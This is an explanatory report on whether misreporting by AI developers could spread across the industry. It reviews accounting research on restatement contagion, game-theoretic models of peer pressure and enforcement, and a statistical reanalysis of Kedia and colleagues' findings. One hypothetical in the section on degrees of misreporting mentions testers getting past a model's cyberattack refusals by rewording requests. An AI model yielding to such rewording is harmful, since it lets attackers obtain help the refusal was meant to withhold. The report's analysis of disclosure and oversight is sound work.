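# Can misreporting by one AI developer spread through the rest of the industry?

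## What counts as misreporting by an AI developer, and what would it mean for it to spread?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the largest. Most of the published information about a developer comes from the developer itself, including how well its models do on tests, which dangers it looked for, what went wrong after release and, if it sells shares, how the business is doing. Customers choose products partly based on this information, investors use it to value companies, and governments often know little else about what happens inside these companies.

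That leaves room for misreporting, which means publishing a statement that gives readers a materially false picture, whether through a false figure, selective reporting or an omission. A false picture is material if it could change a sensible reader's decision, such as whether to buy the model, fund the company or permit a release. Misreporting by one developer is a problem of honesty and policing, but the larger worry is that its rivals might start misreporting because it did. Accounting researchers have studied this possibility in company accounts since the 2000s, and their distinctions apply fairly well to AI, even where their data do not.

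### What developers disclose, and who can check it

The most widely read disclosures are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, used to score and compare AI models. Developers put the scores in launch announcements, where customers, journalists and rivals see them first. Benchmark scores are also the easiest disclosure to check, because anyone with the money can rerun the test if the tasks and the model are both public. But outsiders often cannot find out how many attempts the model had at each task, how much computing time it used, or whether the questions had leaked into its training data. Two honest teams can get different scores from the same model for these reasons, so a gap between a developer's score and an outsider's is not proof of misreporting.

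A system card, also called a model card, is a developer's published account of a model's tests, limits and safeguards. The people who read it carefully are researchers and corporate buyers. They can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but not those the developer ran on earlier, unreleased versions.

Safety frameworks are mostly promises about which risks a developer will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Policymakers and safety researchers read them, and anyone can compare this year's wording with last year's, but only the company's employees and any outsiders it lets in know whether it kept to that wording. Risk reports, in which a developer assesses the dangers its models pose and how well it manages them, have much the same readers and are even harder to check. The evidence tends to be internal, and much of the content is judgment, so two people can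 look at the same test results and disagree about whether a danger is "low".

Developers also publish incident reports, which describe cases where a model caused harm or got around its restrictions. Users, regulators and the people affected read these reports, but the developer holds the logs. An outside victim can at least give its own account, but if there was no outside victim, the incident may stay unknown unless the company or an employee discloses it.

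Finally, a developer that sells shares to the American public must file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a company submits before its first public share sale. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors and their lawyers read such filings closely, and outside accountants audit the yearly financial statements in them. The SEC's role is more limited. On the cover, in wording that is standard for US share sales, Anthropic states that the commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime.

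Securities filings can cover some of the same risks as the safety documents. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) noted that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A developer may therefore describe the same danger in both a risk report and a document governed by securities law, and readers can compare the two.

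### From a flattering chart to a lie

Misreporting comes in degrees. The illustrations here are all hypothetical, and they run from the mildest conduct to the worst.

- A flattering choice of comparison. Hypothetically, a developer's new model scores 71% on a programming benchmark. The launch chart sets it beside a rival's model from the year before, which scored 64%, and leaves out the rival's current model, which scored 73%.
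- Selective reporting. A hypothetical developer runs its model on twelve benchmarks, finds that it leads on five, and publishes those five as "our results".
- A material omission. In a hypothetical system card, the developer reports that its model refused 98% of requests for help with cyberattacks. It does not mention that its own testers got past the refusals within an hour by rewording the requests.
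- A knowingly false statement. A hypothetical developer announces that an outside laboratory tested the model before release. Its executives know that no such test took place.

In the first case, every number on the chart is true, so whether it is misreporting depends on what readers come away believing. A line under the chart naming the rival's newer model would probably keep them from being misled. The cases are also ordered by how blameworthy the conduct is, not how much damage it does. Leaving a failed safeguard out of a report could easily hurt more people than lying about a test score.

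Intent is the hardest thing to establish, even in accounting, where companies follow common rules. In *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, the best-known study of whether misreporting spreads between companies, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) concede that the line between innovative reporting and misconduct is subjective. They note that a firm can spend years in court or with the SEC without any agreement on which side of the line it fell. They study earnings management, the use of accounting choices to make reported profit look better than the business warrants. The term covers both mild and gross cases.

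The severity of misreporting may also affect whether it spreads. Kedia and colleagues expected milder practices to spread more easily, by analogy with how people who see a lot of speeding may start to speed, while people who hear of a murder do not start committing murder. If that holds for AI developers, rivals are more likely to copy a flattering chart than an invented laboratory test. Flattering charts are also the kind of conduct readers are least likely to call misreporting.

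### Restatements, and why researchers rely on them

To test whether misreporting spreads, researchers need to know when it started at each firm, and firms do not announce that at the time. Accounting researchers get around this by using restatements, which are a company's public corrections of financial statements it has already issued. A company may restate voluntarily or under pressure from its auditor or the SEC.

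The General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, published an early count of restatements in *Financial Statement Restatements* (2002). It searched a news database for variations of the word "restate" and found 919 restatements by 845 public companies between January 1997 and June 2002. It included corrections of material misstatements and excluded those that followed from stock splits or changes in accounting principles. Almost 38% concerned revenue. The companies' share prices fell by nearly 10% on average, adjusted for market movements, between the day before the announcement and the day after.

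A restatement gives two dates, the day the company announced it and the start of the period whose figures are being corrected. Researchers treat the start of that period as when the misreporting began. In the 2,376 restatements that Kedia and colleagues collected, that date came an average of 2.6 years before the announcement.

The dates are useful but imperfect. GAO counted restatements for material errors as well as deliberate deception, so a restatement doesn't necessarily mean fraud. The start date often comes from the company's own account, and a company might prefer to admit to two years of misreporting rather than four. Kedia and colleagues think this is less likely when SEC investigators or plaintiffs' lawyers have examined the books. They also acknowledge that a firm may have started earlier with amounts too small to count as material, which their data cannot show.

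A listed AI developer that corrected its accounts would produce the same pair of dates. Benchmark tables and system cards have no established equivalent of such a correction. A developer can revise a score without announcing it, and an outsider would then have to work out when the inflation began from old versions of the page, test records or what former staff say.

### Three effects that share a name

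The discovery of one company's false figures affects other companies in several ways. Researchers use "contagion" or "spillover" for nearly all of these effects, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

When one firm misreports, investors may also mark down the shares of peers that appear to have done nothing wrong. Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008), in *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, found that a damaging restatement at one firm also lowered the share prices of firms in the same industry that had restated nothing. The falls were unrelated to changes in analysts' profit forecasts, which suggests that investors doubted the peers' accounts rather than their business prospects. Share prices fell further for peers with high accruals, meaning income booked but not yet received in cash, because accruals leave more room for optimistic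 reporting. Durnev and Mangen (2006), in *Erroneous Accounting and Industry Investment Efficiency*, measured a small average drop of 0.34% for competitors over three days, compared with about 8.3% for the restating firms. In AI, the equivalent would be buyers or investors catching one developer inflating a score and then trusting other developers' scores less.

Rivals may also make bad decisions because they believed the false figures. Durnev and Mangen argue that this accounts for part of the share-price drop, because competitors had planned their own investments around a rival's erroneous accounts and investors saw after the correction that the money had been misdirected. The competitors that had invested least efficiently lost the most. Beatty, Liao and Yu (2013), in *The spillover effect of fraudulent financial reporting on peer firms' investments*, found that peers raised their investment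 while a high-profile fraud was still running, as in the often-cited case of the telecommunications company WorldCom. Firms may then respond to one another's investments, and Ditzen, Grieser and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Spillover Effects of Financial Restatements on Corporate Investment*, separate these further rounds from a peer's direct response to the information in a firm's disclosures. In a hypothetical AI version, a developer spends a year and a great deal of computing power chasing an ability that its rival's model never had, wasting money but not misleading anyone itself.

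Contagion in the strict sense means that a firm begins to misreport because a peer did. Only this bears on whether inflated claims could spread through the AI industry. A fall in peers' share prices cannot establish it, as Kedia and colleagues point out, because investors who mark a peer down may suspect it of past manipulation or of overinvestment, and neither shows what it will do next. The fall could even discourage misreporting, since managers who see a scandal lower their own share price might become more careful.

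### Before or after the news broke

Suppose two firms in one industry both turn out to have misreported. The second may have copied the first, or both may have faced the same pressures without either influencing the other (a common cause). The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. The invented example below gives two possible starting dates for the second firm.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
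| January 2001 | Firm X begins to inflate its profits. The public does not know. |
| June 2002 | Early start: Firm Y begins to inflate its profits. |
| August 2003 | Firm X announces a restatement. |
| October 2003 | Late start: Firm Y begins to inflate its profits. |

If Y began misreporting in June 2002, it was not copying a public scandal, because there was no scandal yet. A slump in sales or nervous lenders could have led both firms to misreport. If Y began in October 2003, it may have imitated X, since its managers could read how X had done it and see what X had suffered for it, which may have been very little.

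Y's later start only suggests contagion, because the slump that tempted X might have continued and tempted Y too. Kevin Koh, one of the researchers, gave an example in the American Accounting Association's *Painful though they are, company restatements spur similar misreporting by others*. America Service Group, a healthcare provider, restated its earnings after revealing almost $2.5 million of manipulation over five years. Within two and a half months, three other firms in its industry had begun managing their earnings, according to their own later restatements. Koh added that with so few firms the link may be coincidence, and that the case for contagion rests on the pattern across thousands of firms. Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026) dispute that pattern in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*. Using revised measurements, they found that peers mostly manipulated at the same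 time as the restating firm, not afterwards.

The cause is also ambiguous if Y began misreporting before the announcement. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that Y might have known about X privately, through an auditor or board member the two firms shared. If Y began for that reason, it is contagion by any sensible definition, but a common cause could also explain why Y began before the announcement.

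Misreporting can also spread in a way that the dates don't reveal, and this may be the most important route for AI. Y may see X report better results than Y can honestly match, and inflate its own to keep up, without knowing that X's figures are false. Because this happens before X's inflation is detected, the method counts it among the early starts and can't distinguish it from two firms responding to the same pressure. If neither firm ever comes under scrutiny, the episode won't appear in the data at all, because Kedia and colleagues could only date misreporting that eventually came out. They cite an estimate that about 7% of firms commit fraud in a given year, and consider the chance of detection small.

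Restatement studies therefore mainly test whether firms imitate misconduct that has already become public. AI developers publish new scores every few months, and a developer deciding how to present its own looks at its rival's latest score, which may never be corrected.

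## Why would one firm's inflated report lead its rivals to inflate theirs?

In the model in *Accounting Manipulation, Peer Pressure, and Internal Control* (Gao and Zhang, 2017), a manager who only suspects that a rival's report is false can still feel pressure to misreport. The two managers decide separately, without seeing each other's books, and the pressure can arise before any misreporting is exposed.

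The model has two firms, A and B, with correlated prospects, so news about one is also evidence about the other. Each manager knows whether their own firm is good or bad, but investors see only the two published reports. Managers care partly about their firm's eventual value and partly about today's share price, perhaps because they hold shares, fear a takeover or need to raise money. Good firms report honestly. The manager of a bad firm can try to pass it off as good, but this harms the firm because covering up takes time and distorts business decisions.

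Investors in the model know that some good reports are fake, so they discount all good reports. They also compare the two firms' reports. A good report from A looks suspicious if B, which is in the same business, reports a bad year, but if both report a good year, each report makes the other more believable.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, and the example is simpler than the full model. There is a 0.4 chance that both firms are good, a 0.4 chance that both are bad, a 0.1 chance that only A is good, and a 0.1 chance that only B is good. If A is bad, it fakes a good report half the time. A's share price equals the probability that A is good, given both reports.

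Suppose B always reports honestly. If A reports that it is good, the price depends on what B reports:

- B reports good. The chance that both firms really are good is 0.4. The chance that B is good while A is bad and faking is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The price is 0.4 ÷ 0.45 = 0.889.
- B reports bad. The chance that A is good and B is bad is 0.1. The chance that both are bad and A is faking is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The price is 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 0.333.

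If A is bad, its manager knows that B is probably bad too. A is bad with probability 0.5, and the probability that A is bad and B is good is 0.1, so B will report good with probability 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and bad with probability 0.8. A faked report therefore earns an expected price of 0.2 × 0.889 + 0.8 × 0.333 = 0.444.

Now suppose that a bad B also fakes half the time.

- Both report good. The chance that A really is good is 0.4 (B is good too) plus 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 (B is faking), or 0.45. The chance that A is faking is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 (B is good) plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 (B is faking too), or 0.15. The price is 0.45 ÷ 0.6 = 0.75.
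- A reports good and B reports bad. The chance that A is good is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that A is faking is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. The price is 0.05 ÷ 0.15 = 0.333, as before.

The manager of a bad A now expects a good report from B with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The expected price after a faked report rises to 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.333 = 0.583.

If A honestly issues a bad report, it earns 0 whatever B does, because only bad firms issue bad reports. So B's faking makes A's faking about 31% more rewarding. Suppose A's manager will fake only if the reward exceeds 0.5, because of the risk and effort involved. This manager reports honestly if B does but fakes if B fakes, which is contagion in the strict sense. Economists call such choices strategic complements, meaning that more of one party's action makes the other want to do more of it too.

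B's faking helps a bad A that also fakes, even when investors know exactly how often each firm fakes. It makes a matching good report from B more likely but less valuable, and for investors these effects cancel out. A's average price after a good report is 0.667 whether or not B fakes. But the manager of a bad A knows that A is bad, and so puts the chance that B is bad at 0.8, while investors who have seen only A's good report put it at 0.4. Investors therefore trust a good report from B more than A's manager would, and a bad A gains from the difference. This gain comes at the expense of honest firms, since B's faking lowers a good A's expected price from 0.778 to 0.708.

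The example fixes A's faking at half the time. In the full model, each manager chooses how much to manipulate, and more manipulation by one makes it more rewarding for the other. Each responds to the other's increases until the growing downsides of manipulation outweigh the gain. Researchers could test one prediction of the model. If one firm ties its manager's pay more closely to the share price, managers at related firms should manipulate more too, even though their own pay terms haven't changed. This would be better evidence of contagion than the dates when two firms began misreporting, as long as the pay change was unrelated to industry conditions.

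### Why firms would spend too little on preventing it

A company's internal controls are its procedures for preventing and catching errors or manipulation in its reports. In the model, each firm chooses how good its controls are before its manager decides whether to manipulate. Firms want some control because manipulation wastes money. But controls also cost money, so a firm stops spending on them once another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of its own waste.

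This calculation leaves out the benefit to the other firm of the controls a firm pays for. Suppose B, in the worked example, installs controls that stop half of its manager's fakes. If B is bad, it then issues a false report a quarter of the time, and the price A can expect after a faked report falls from 0.583 to 0.524. A's manager has less reason to manipulate, so A wastes less money. Since neither firm counts the other's savings, both spend too little on controls. Gao and Zhang show that a legal minimum for this spending could leave both firms better off.

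Making firms disclose their controls would not solve the underinvestment, because in the model everyone can already see them. Gao and Zhang therefore oppose proposals to make the internal-control rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act optional. The US passed that law in 2002 after a wave of accounting scandals. Gao and Zhang acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the drawbacks of regulation, such as regulators who know too little or side with the industry. The result also depends on what controls do. In a variant where controls make manipulation harder but don't catch it, firms want no controls at all if manipulation is otherwise easy, so the question of underinvestment doesn't arise.

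### Getting away with it

In Gao and Zhang's model, managers respond to what they expect investors to believe. Managers may also respond to what happens to firms that get caught. In the economic theory of crime that Becker (1968) founded, roughly, a person offends if the gain is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. But few managers know that chance. In Sah (1990), *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, people estimate it from limited information, mostly their own experience and that of people they know.

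A hypothetical manager could gain $5 million from misreporting but would lose $50 million if punished. If the manager thinks the chance of punishment is 12%, the expected cost is $6 million, so honest reporting is the better choice. Then a competitor restates its accounts and is barely punished. The law and the regulator haven't changed, but the manager now puts the chance of punishment at 8%. The expected cost falls to $4 million, which is less than the gain, so misreporting looks worthwhile.

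Kedia and colleagues apply this reasoning to restatements, and add that peers can learn from an announcement how the misreporting was done. They note that only 2.4% of firms faced a class-action lawsuit between 1997 and 2008. With so few cases to learn from, one prominent case could greatly change a manager's estimate of the chance of punishment. Seeing a competitor end up in court could also raise that estimate. Unlike the pressure in Gao and Zhang's model, this learning requires the manager to have heard about the misconduct, publicly or privately.

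The real chance of punishment may fall as well. Petacchi and Nagar (2014), in *A Model of Aggregate Reporting Quality*, consider a regulator that can afford a fixed number of inspections. When more firms misreport, each is less likely to face one, which is known as enforcement thinning. In their main numerical example there are 150 good firms, 850 bad firms and 100 inspections. Good firms report truthfully, bad firms may claim to be good, and the regulator picks at random among all the firms that report good results. A truly good firm is worth 1, and the penalty for a manager who gets caught is also 1. Their formulas give these results:

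| Bad firms misreporting | Chance of inspection | Share price if not caught | Expected payoff from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| 80 | 43% | 0.77 | about 0 |
| 300 | 22% | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 850 | 10% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

A bad firm that reports honestly gets 0, and a lone misreporter gets less, so if nobody else misreports, nobody wants to start. But if all 850 bad firms misreport, none of them wants to stop. The tipping point between these two stable situations is about 80 misreporting firms. The third column shows that investors pay less for good reports when more of them are false. This works against contagion, but here the falling chance of inspection outweighs it. With a penalty of 2, every firm reports honestly, and with a penalty of 0.02, every bad firm misreports.

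Petacchi and Nagar conjecture that a temporary crackdown could permanently move an industry from widespread misreporting to honesty. But *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* estimates that a 10% drop in the SEC's marginal enforcement costs reduces earnings management by only 0.8% on average. This small average effect doesn't rule out a tipping point, because in Petacchi and Nagar's model small changes in enforcement usually have no effect, but a small change that crosses a threshold has a very large effect.

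### When peers stop disapproving

People may also avoid misreporting because they would feel bad about it, and how bad they feel can depend on what their peers do. Fischer and Huddart (2008), in *Optimal Contracting With Endogenous Social Norms*, model this with employees who can work harder, manipulate their results, or both. How much manipulation bothers an employee depends on a norm, which is a weighted average of the employee's own standard and a social standard. The social standard weakens as the employee's peers manipulate more on average, so manipulation bothers the employee less.

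When employees respond to the average, any initial change in manipulation grows. Suppose each employee matches half of any rise in the average, and something raises everyone's manipulation by 1 unit. The higher average adds another half unit, then a quarter, and so on, until the total increase approaches 2 units. Fischer and Huddart assume that people never give the social standard full weight, so the process always settles. Each set of incentives has only one outcome, without the sudden jumps that thin enforcement can produce. Bonuses can start the process because an employer who sees only the results rewards both hard work and manipulation. A stronger bonus leads people to do more of both, and the extra manipulation weakens the norm.

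The peers in this model belong to the same organization or profession. Whether managers at rival firms count as peers is less clear, and an experiment suggests the answer could matter a great deal. Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve 20 number puzzles, at 50 cents each. In most sessions the students scored themselves, shredded their worksheets and paid themselves, so they could easily cheat. In some of these sessions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full payment.

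When the actor wore a plain T-shirt and looked like a fellow student, 9 of 37 students also claimed to have solved all 20 puzzles. When he wore a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt, only 1 of 28 did, and that group cheated less than students who saw no actor. The actor went unpunished in both cases, so learning about penalties can't explain the difference. If rival firms behave similarly, managers might copy a competitor they identify with and try to distance themselves from one they look down on.

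Gino and colleagues also tested whether reminding people that cheating is wrong can make them more honest, an effect psychologists call salience. In an experiment with 92 students, the actor only asked, before the task, whether it was OK to cheat. The experimenter answered that the students could do whatever they wanted. These students claimed fewer solved puzzles than others who could cheat but hadn't heard the question. If a scandal similarly makes managers think about their own standards, it could reduce misreporting even when nobody is punished.

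The evidence for salience is weak, however. In replies to Many Co-Authors' *Living #135* (2023), a web page about where the paper's data came from, Ayal and Ariely both said that they had never had the raw data for either experiment and that the data needed to reproduce the results were unavailable. Ayal pointed to later experiments by other researchers that support the finding about group membership, but those don't test the effect of simply asking about cheating. Gino and colleagues had also relied on an earlier study in which students stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. When several research teams repeated that study, the reminder had no observable effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*. Students who listed the commandments reported solving about 0.11 more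 problems than students who listed books they had read. A scandal may still make some managers more honest, but these experiments give little reason to expect it.

### Contests judged by rank

Firms are sometimes rewarded for ranking first. Customers may buy the product with the highest score, or investors may fund the fastest-growing firm. Gao and Zhang cite work by Carlin, Davies and Iannaccone showing that firms' disclosure decisions affect one another when payoffs depend on rank, as in a tournament. They also mention allegations that WorldCom's false figures left other telecommunications companies to choose between committing fraud and looking like losers.

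In a hypothetical case, firms X and Y are competing for a sale, and their products would honestly score 70 and 71 on a test. Y can add up to 4 points to its score without much risk of discovery. If both firms are honest, Y wins and has no reason to inflate its score. If X inflates its score to 73, Y loses the sale unless it adds more than 2 points, so it may well do so. Y may do this even if it doesn't suspect that X's score is false, because an honest score would leave it in second place.

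But if X claims a score of 80, Y can't catch up within its limit of 4 points. Inflating its score would add risk without winning the sale, so Y might as well be honest. So when only first place has value, a modest exaggeration could spread more easily than an enormous one. The outcome would be different if second place also had some value, because Y would have to worry about the firm ranked below it.

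### When a rival's misreporting doesn't spread

A firm may also bias its report to influence a competitor. *Oligopoly, Disclosure, and Earnings Management* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2010) models two firms that each decide how much to produce without knowing the other's production costs. If one firm appears to have low costs, its competitor expects it to produce a lot and cuts back. Both firms therefore bias their reports to make their costs look lower than they are. Neither is fooled, but together they produce less, so the price rises and both earn more.

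In this setting, the firm with the lower cost of misreporting does more of it. Gao and Zhang note from Bagnoli and Watts's numerical results that when the difference in cost is large enough, the firms' choices become strategic substitutes, meaning that more misreporting by one leads to less by the other. Leaving out bad results can also either encourage or discourage a rival from doing the same. Gao and Zhang cite a model by Kartik, Lee and Suen in which two parties decide whether to disclose what they know. One party's openness encourages the other's if hiding information is costly, but discourages it if disclosing information is costly.

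Even in Gao and Zhang's setting, the pressure disappears if manipulation leaves reports as informative as before. If every firm overstated its profit by exactly 5% and investors knew it, they could correct every figure. B's report would still be as good a check on A's, so A would gain nothing from B's exaggeration. Gao and Zhang prove that when profits can take any value, rather than just good or bad, manipulation spreads only if the firms' prospects are correlated and manipulation makes reports noisier. They think the assumption of noisier reports is at least as realistic as the alternative, which seems fair because investors rarely know how much each firm has exaggerated. If some firms add nothing and others add 20%, no single correction will work for all of them.

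### What would have to be true of AI developers

Gao and Zhang's model applies to AI only if progress at different developers is correlated. One developer's announcement of a large advance would then make a similar claim from another more believable, and an announcement of disappointing results would make such a claim less believable. If each developer's progress depended only on its own discoveries, investors could learn nothing about it from a rival's report, so inflating that report would not put pressure on other developers in this way. A contest for first place can create pressure without this correlation, because only the ranking matters.

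The people who decide what a developer publishes would also have to care about its valuation before outsiders find out what its models can really do. This would be the share price for a listed company, and could be the terms of the next funding round for a private one. If these people cared only about the company's eventual value, they would have no reason in this model to inflate anything, since doing so costs money and the truth comes out in the end. Developers would also have to exaggerate by different and unpredictable amounts. Otherwise, readers could correct for the exaggeration by marking every claim down by the same percentage.

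Finally, independent tests would have to be few or weak. Investors in the model rely on B's report because they have no better way to check A's. Suppose outside testers in the worked example expose half of A's fakes before investors set the price. The expected price of an attempted fake then falls from 0.444 to 0.294 if B is honest, and from 0.583 to 0.357 if B fakes. The extra reward that A gets from B's faking shrinks by more than half, from 0.139 to 0.063. If the testers caught every fake, A would gain nothing from faking, however much B exaggerated.

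## Do accounting restatements show misreporting spreading to peer firms?

Kedia and colleagues found that US companies began misreporting more often when many of their peers had just restated, as we would expect if misreporting spreads once it becomes public. Lewis-Western and colleagues reproduced this result in 2026, but no longer found it after reducing what they regard as errors in measuring the key variables. Both teams found signs that misreporting clusters among peers, but they disagree about whether peers misreport more after a firm restates.

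### How the 2015 study worked

Kedia and colleagues took 179 restatements from the GAO's list, covering 1997 to 1999, and 2,197 from the commercial database Audit Analytics, covering 2000 to 2008. They left out restatements that raised past profits, because they wanted cases that peers might want to imitate. They kept restatements with no net effect on profit, since these often involved booking revenue too early or costs too late. Of the 2,376 restating firms, they dropped 127 that had begun misreporting before 1997, when the list of announcements starts, which left 2,249.

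The study recorded whether each firm began misreporting in each year. A firm that began in 1999 counts as "no" for 1997 and 1998 and "yes" for 1999, then leaves the data because the study is about starting, not continuing. Firms that never restated count as "no" in every year. Firms began misreporting in 2.4% of the 57,288 firm-years. That is about 1,400 starts, so more than a third of the 2,249 firms apparently lacked the financial data needed for the analysis.

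The analysis compares two percentages. Suppose a firm begins misreporting on January 1, 2001, in an industry of 200 firms. If four other firms announced restatements during 2000, the public share is 2%. If three more began misreporting during 2000 but had not yet admitted it, the hidden share is 1.5%. If public restatements spread misreporting, a higher public share should lead to more new misreporting among industries with the same hidden share. The analysis includes the hidden share to account for common causes, which should also affect firms that start before there is any scandal to copy.

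Firms that never restated have no start date from which to count back a year, so Kedia and colleagues assigned each one a random start month, drawn in the same proportions as among restating firms. They also adjusted for each firm's size, debt, profitability, share returns and market valuation, and for valuation and competition in its industry. Their industry groups are broad, and one includes both software companies and advertising agencies. They then repeated the analysis using firms in the same metropolitan area instead of the same industry.

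### A few extra firms in every thousand

The share of an industry's firms that had publicly restated predicted new misreporting. In 1997–1999, each additional percentage point was associated with about 14% higher odds that a firm would start misreporting (coefficient 13.337). In 2000–2002, the increase was about 5% per point (coefficient 5.297). Both coefficients had p-values below 0.01, meaning that an association this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if none existed.

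Kedia and colleagues compared firms at the 25th percentile of the public share, where no industry peer had restated in the past year, with firms at the 75th, where 2.7% had. Firms at the 75th percentile were 15% more likely to begin misreporting in the earlier period and 11% more likely in the later one. Since about 2.4% of firms begin misreporting in an average year, these increases amount to only about 0.35 and 0.28 percentage points, or three or four more firms in every 1,000.

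The 15% is relative to the 2.4% baseline, which is an average over all twelve years. The study's coefficients imply that only about 1% of firms a year began misreporting in 1997–1999, so three or four extra firms per thousand would have been a rise of about a third. But few industries can have had a public share of 2.7% at that time, because only about 60 of the roughly 6,700 firms in the sample announced restatements each year.

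Of the 2,249 firms in the study that began misreporting, 1,229 (55%) did so within a year of a restatement by an industry peer. That share doesn't by itself show imitation, because more than half of all the firm-years in the data also followed a peer's restatement, including those of firms that never restated. In a large industry, at least one firm has nearly always restated recently.

The city results matter because firms in one city often belong to different industries, so a slump in one industry would not affect them all. The city coefficients were 6.051 (p = 0.04) in 1997–1999 and 3.491 (p < 0.01) in 2000–2002. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile added one or two firms per thousand, about half the industry effect. Kedia and colleagues regard this as stronger evidence that managers learn from one another. However, they tested industry and city separately, and industries tend to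 gather in particular cities, so some of the city effect could be the industry effect again. In the ten-firm example they use to explain their method, four of the firms share both an industry and a city.

### Which restatements firms seemed to copy

Managers who copy a peer's misreporting might also copy its method, so Kedia and colleagues tested each kind of account separately. In both 1997–1999 and 2000–2002, firms were more likely to start misreporting revenue after industry peers had restated revenue. Evidence of the same pattern for expenses was weak in 1997–1999 (p = 0.09) but stronger in 2000–2002 (p = 0.01). For assets, inventory and restructuring costs, it was weak in both periods (p = 0.07).

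This fits imitation, but the evidence would be more convincing if revenue restatements had predicted revenue misreporting better than they predicted expense misreporting. Kedia and colleagues could not make that comparison because each of their tests excluded firms that had restated other items. A common cause can also affect a single kind of account. If an industry adopts a new type of contract that makes it hard to tell when revenue is earned, several firms may book revenue too early without copying anyone.

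The size of the restating firm made a clearer difference. The coefficient was statistically significant in all four periods the study examined when the restating firm was larger than the industry median, and in none of them when it was smaller. The coefficients were also far apart from 2000 onwards, at 9.7 for larger firms and 4.9 for smaller ones in 2000–2002, and 18.9 and 1.0 in 2003–2005. Over the same years, restatements announced in a press release were also more strongly associated with new misreporting than those disclosed less prominently.

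These results are some of the study's best evidence for contagion, since managers can only learn from restatements they hear about. Another possible explanation is that trouble at a large firm is a sign of trouble across its industry, which would give other firms their own reasons to misreport.

The study found no significant effect after the most severe restatements, meaning the 25% with the largest overstatements relative to the firm's assets. The coefficient was positive and very large in 1997–1999 (46.5, p = 0.13) and negative in the three later periods. Kedia and colleagues had predicted that managers would not imitate extreme conduct. The later estimates are consistent with that prediction but too imprecise to establish it.

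### The weak evidence that punishment stopped imitation

To test whether punishment discouraged imitation, Kedia and colleagues split the public share by whether the SEC had acted against the restating firm, counting only SEC involvement that became public before the peer's start date. They also split it by whether the firm had faced a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of a large group of investors. Only restatements without punishment had a statistically significant association with new misreporting, and Kedia and colleagues concluded that enforcement deters imitation.

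The coefficients give much less support to that conclusion. The table shows the industry results, with p-values in brackets.

| Period | SEC action | No SEC action | Class action | No class action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 29.5 (0.33) | 12.7 (0.01) | 29.5 (0.20) | 12.4 (0.02) |
| 2000–2002 | 4.3 (0.20) | 5.4 (<0.01) | 4.3 (0.19) | 5.4 (<0.01) |
| 2003–2005 | 7.8 (0.25) | 1.9 (0.40) | 7.6 (0.27) | 1.9 (0.42) |
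| 2006–2008 | 7.8 (0.18) | 2.4 (0.08) | 7.5 (0.20) | 2.5 (0.08) |

The coefficients for punished firms are higher in three of the four periods, though they should be lower if punishment deterred peers. They are not statistically significant because so few firms were punished that even a large estimate could be indistinguishable from zero. Of the 2,376 restating firms, 291 faced SEC action and 507 faced a class action, and for 1997–1999 the numbers were only 40 and 44.

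The exception is 2000–2002, when the coefficient was 1.2 lower after SEC action. That difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was about 3.3 going by the published p-value, and a difference normally has to be about twice its standard error to be significant.

In the city results, the coefficients for punished firms in 1997–1999 were negative, as Kedia and colleagues expected, but again very imprecise. In every later period, they were higher than those for unpunished firms. The study has too few punished firms to show whether punishment deters imitation, so these results don't mean that punishment encourages it.

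### Did contagion stop in 2003 and then return?

Kedia and colleagues report that contagion stopped in 2003–2005, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and reappeared within industries in 2006–2008. They suggest that the law's "sting" had worn off. If so, tighter rules can stop misreporting from spreading, but only for a few years. The third column below uses the study's estimates to compare a public share of zero with one of 2.7%, as before.

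| Period | Industry coefficient (p-value) | Extra firms per 1,000 | City coefficient (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 13.337 (<0.01) | 3.5 | 6.051 (0.04) |
| 2000–2002 | 5.297 (<0.01) | 2.8 | 3.491 (<0.01) |
| 2003–2005 | 2.681 (0.15) | 2.4 | 1.237 (0.26) |
| 2006–2008 | 3.093 (0.01) | 2.2 | 0.766 (0.51) |

The claim that the effect paused and then returned depends on one industry result missing statistical significance and the next one reaching it. The two coefficients differ by only about 0.4, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 2.2. In extra firms per thousand, the estimate for the supposed pause is slightly higher than the one for the supposed return. A p-value of 0.15 means that the data could not rule out an effect of zero, not that the effect was zero.

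The drop from 5.297 to 2.681 could be due to chance, since the standard error of the second figure alone is about 1.9. The drop from the 1997–1999 figure is larger, but the restatements for those years came from a different source. Kedia and colleagues chose not to pool the two sources because each may have missed different cases.

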